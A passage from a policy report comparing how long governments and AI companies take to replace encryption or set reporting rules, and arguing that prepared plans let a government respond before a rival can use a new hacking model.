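| OpenAI and Anthropic replacing their own encryption | announced December 2026 | planned for the first half of 2027 | up to 7 months |
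| Writing US reporting rules for AI developers | October 2023 | proposed in September 2024, never completed | more than 10 months to a proposal |
| US agencies replacing their encryption | ordered June 2026 | 2030 to 2035 | about 4 to 9 years |

Preparation can shorten some of these times. A government that already has the legal power to demand information doesn't have to write a new rule during a crisis, and a company that knows where it uses a vulnerable program can install a fix sooner. RAND's participants asked for prepared plans for the same reason.

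Suppose a government accepts a warning six months before a rival can use a new hacking model. If the necessary fixes take two months to install, the government has four months to spare. If it instead starts talks, and they take as long as the incident channel has taken so far, the rival will be able to use the model before the talks produce anything.
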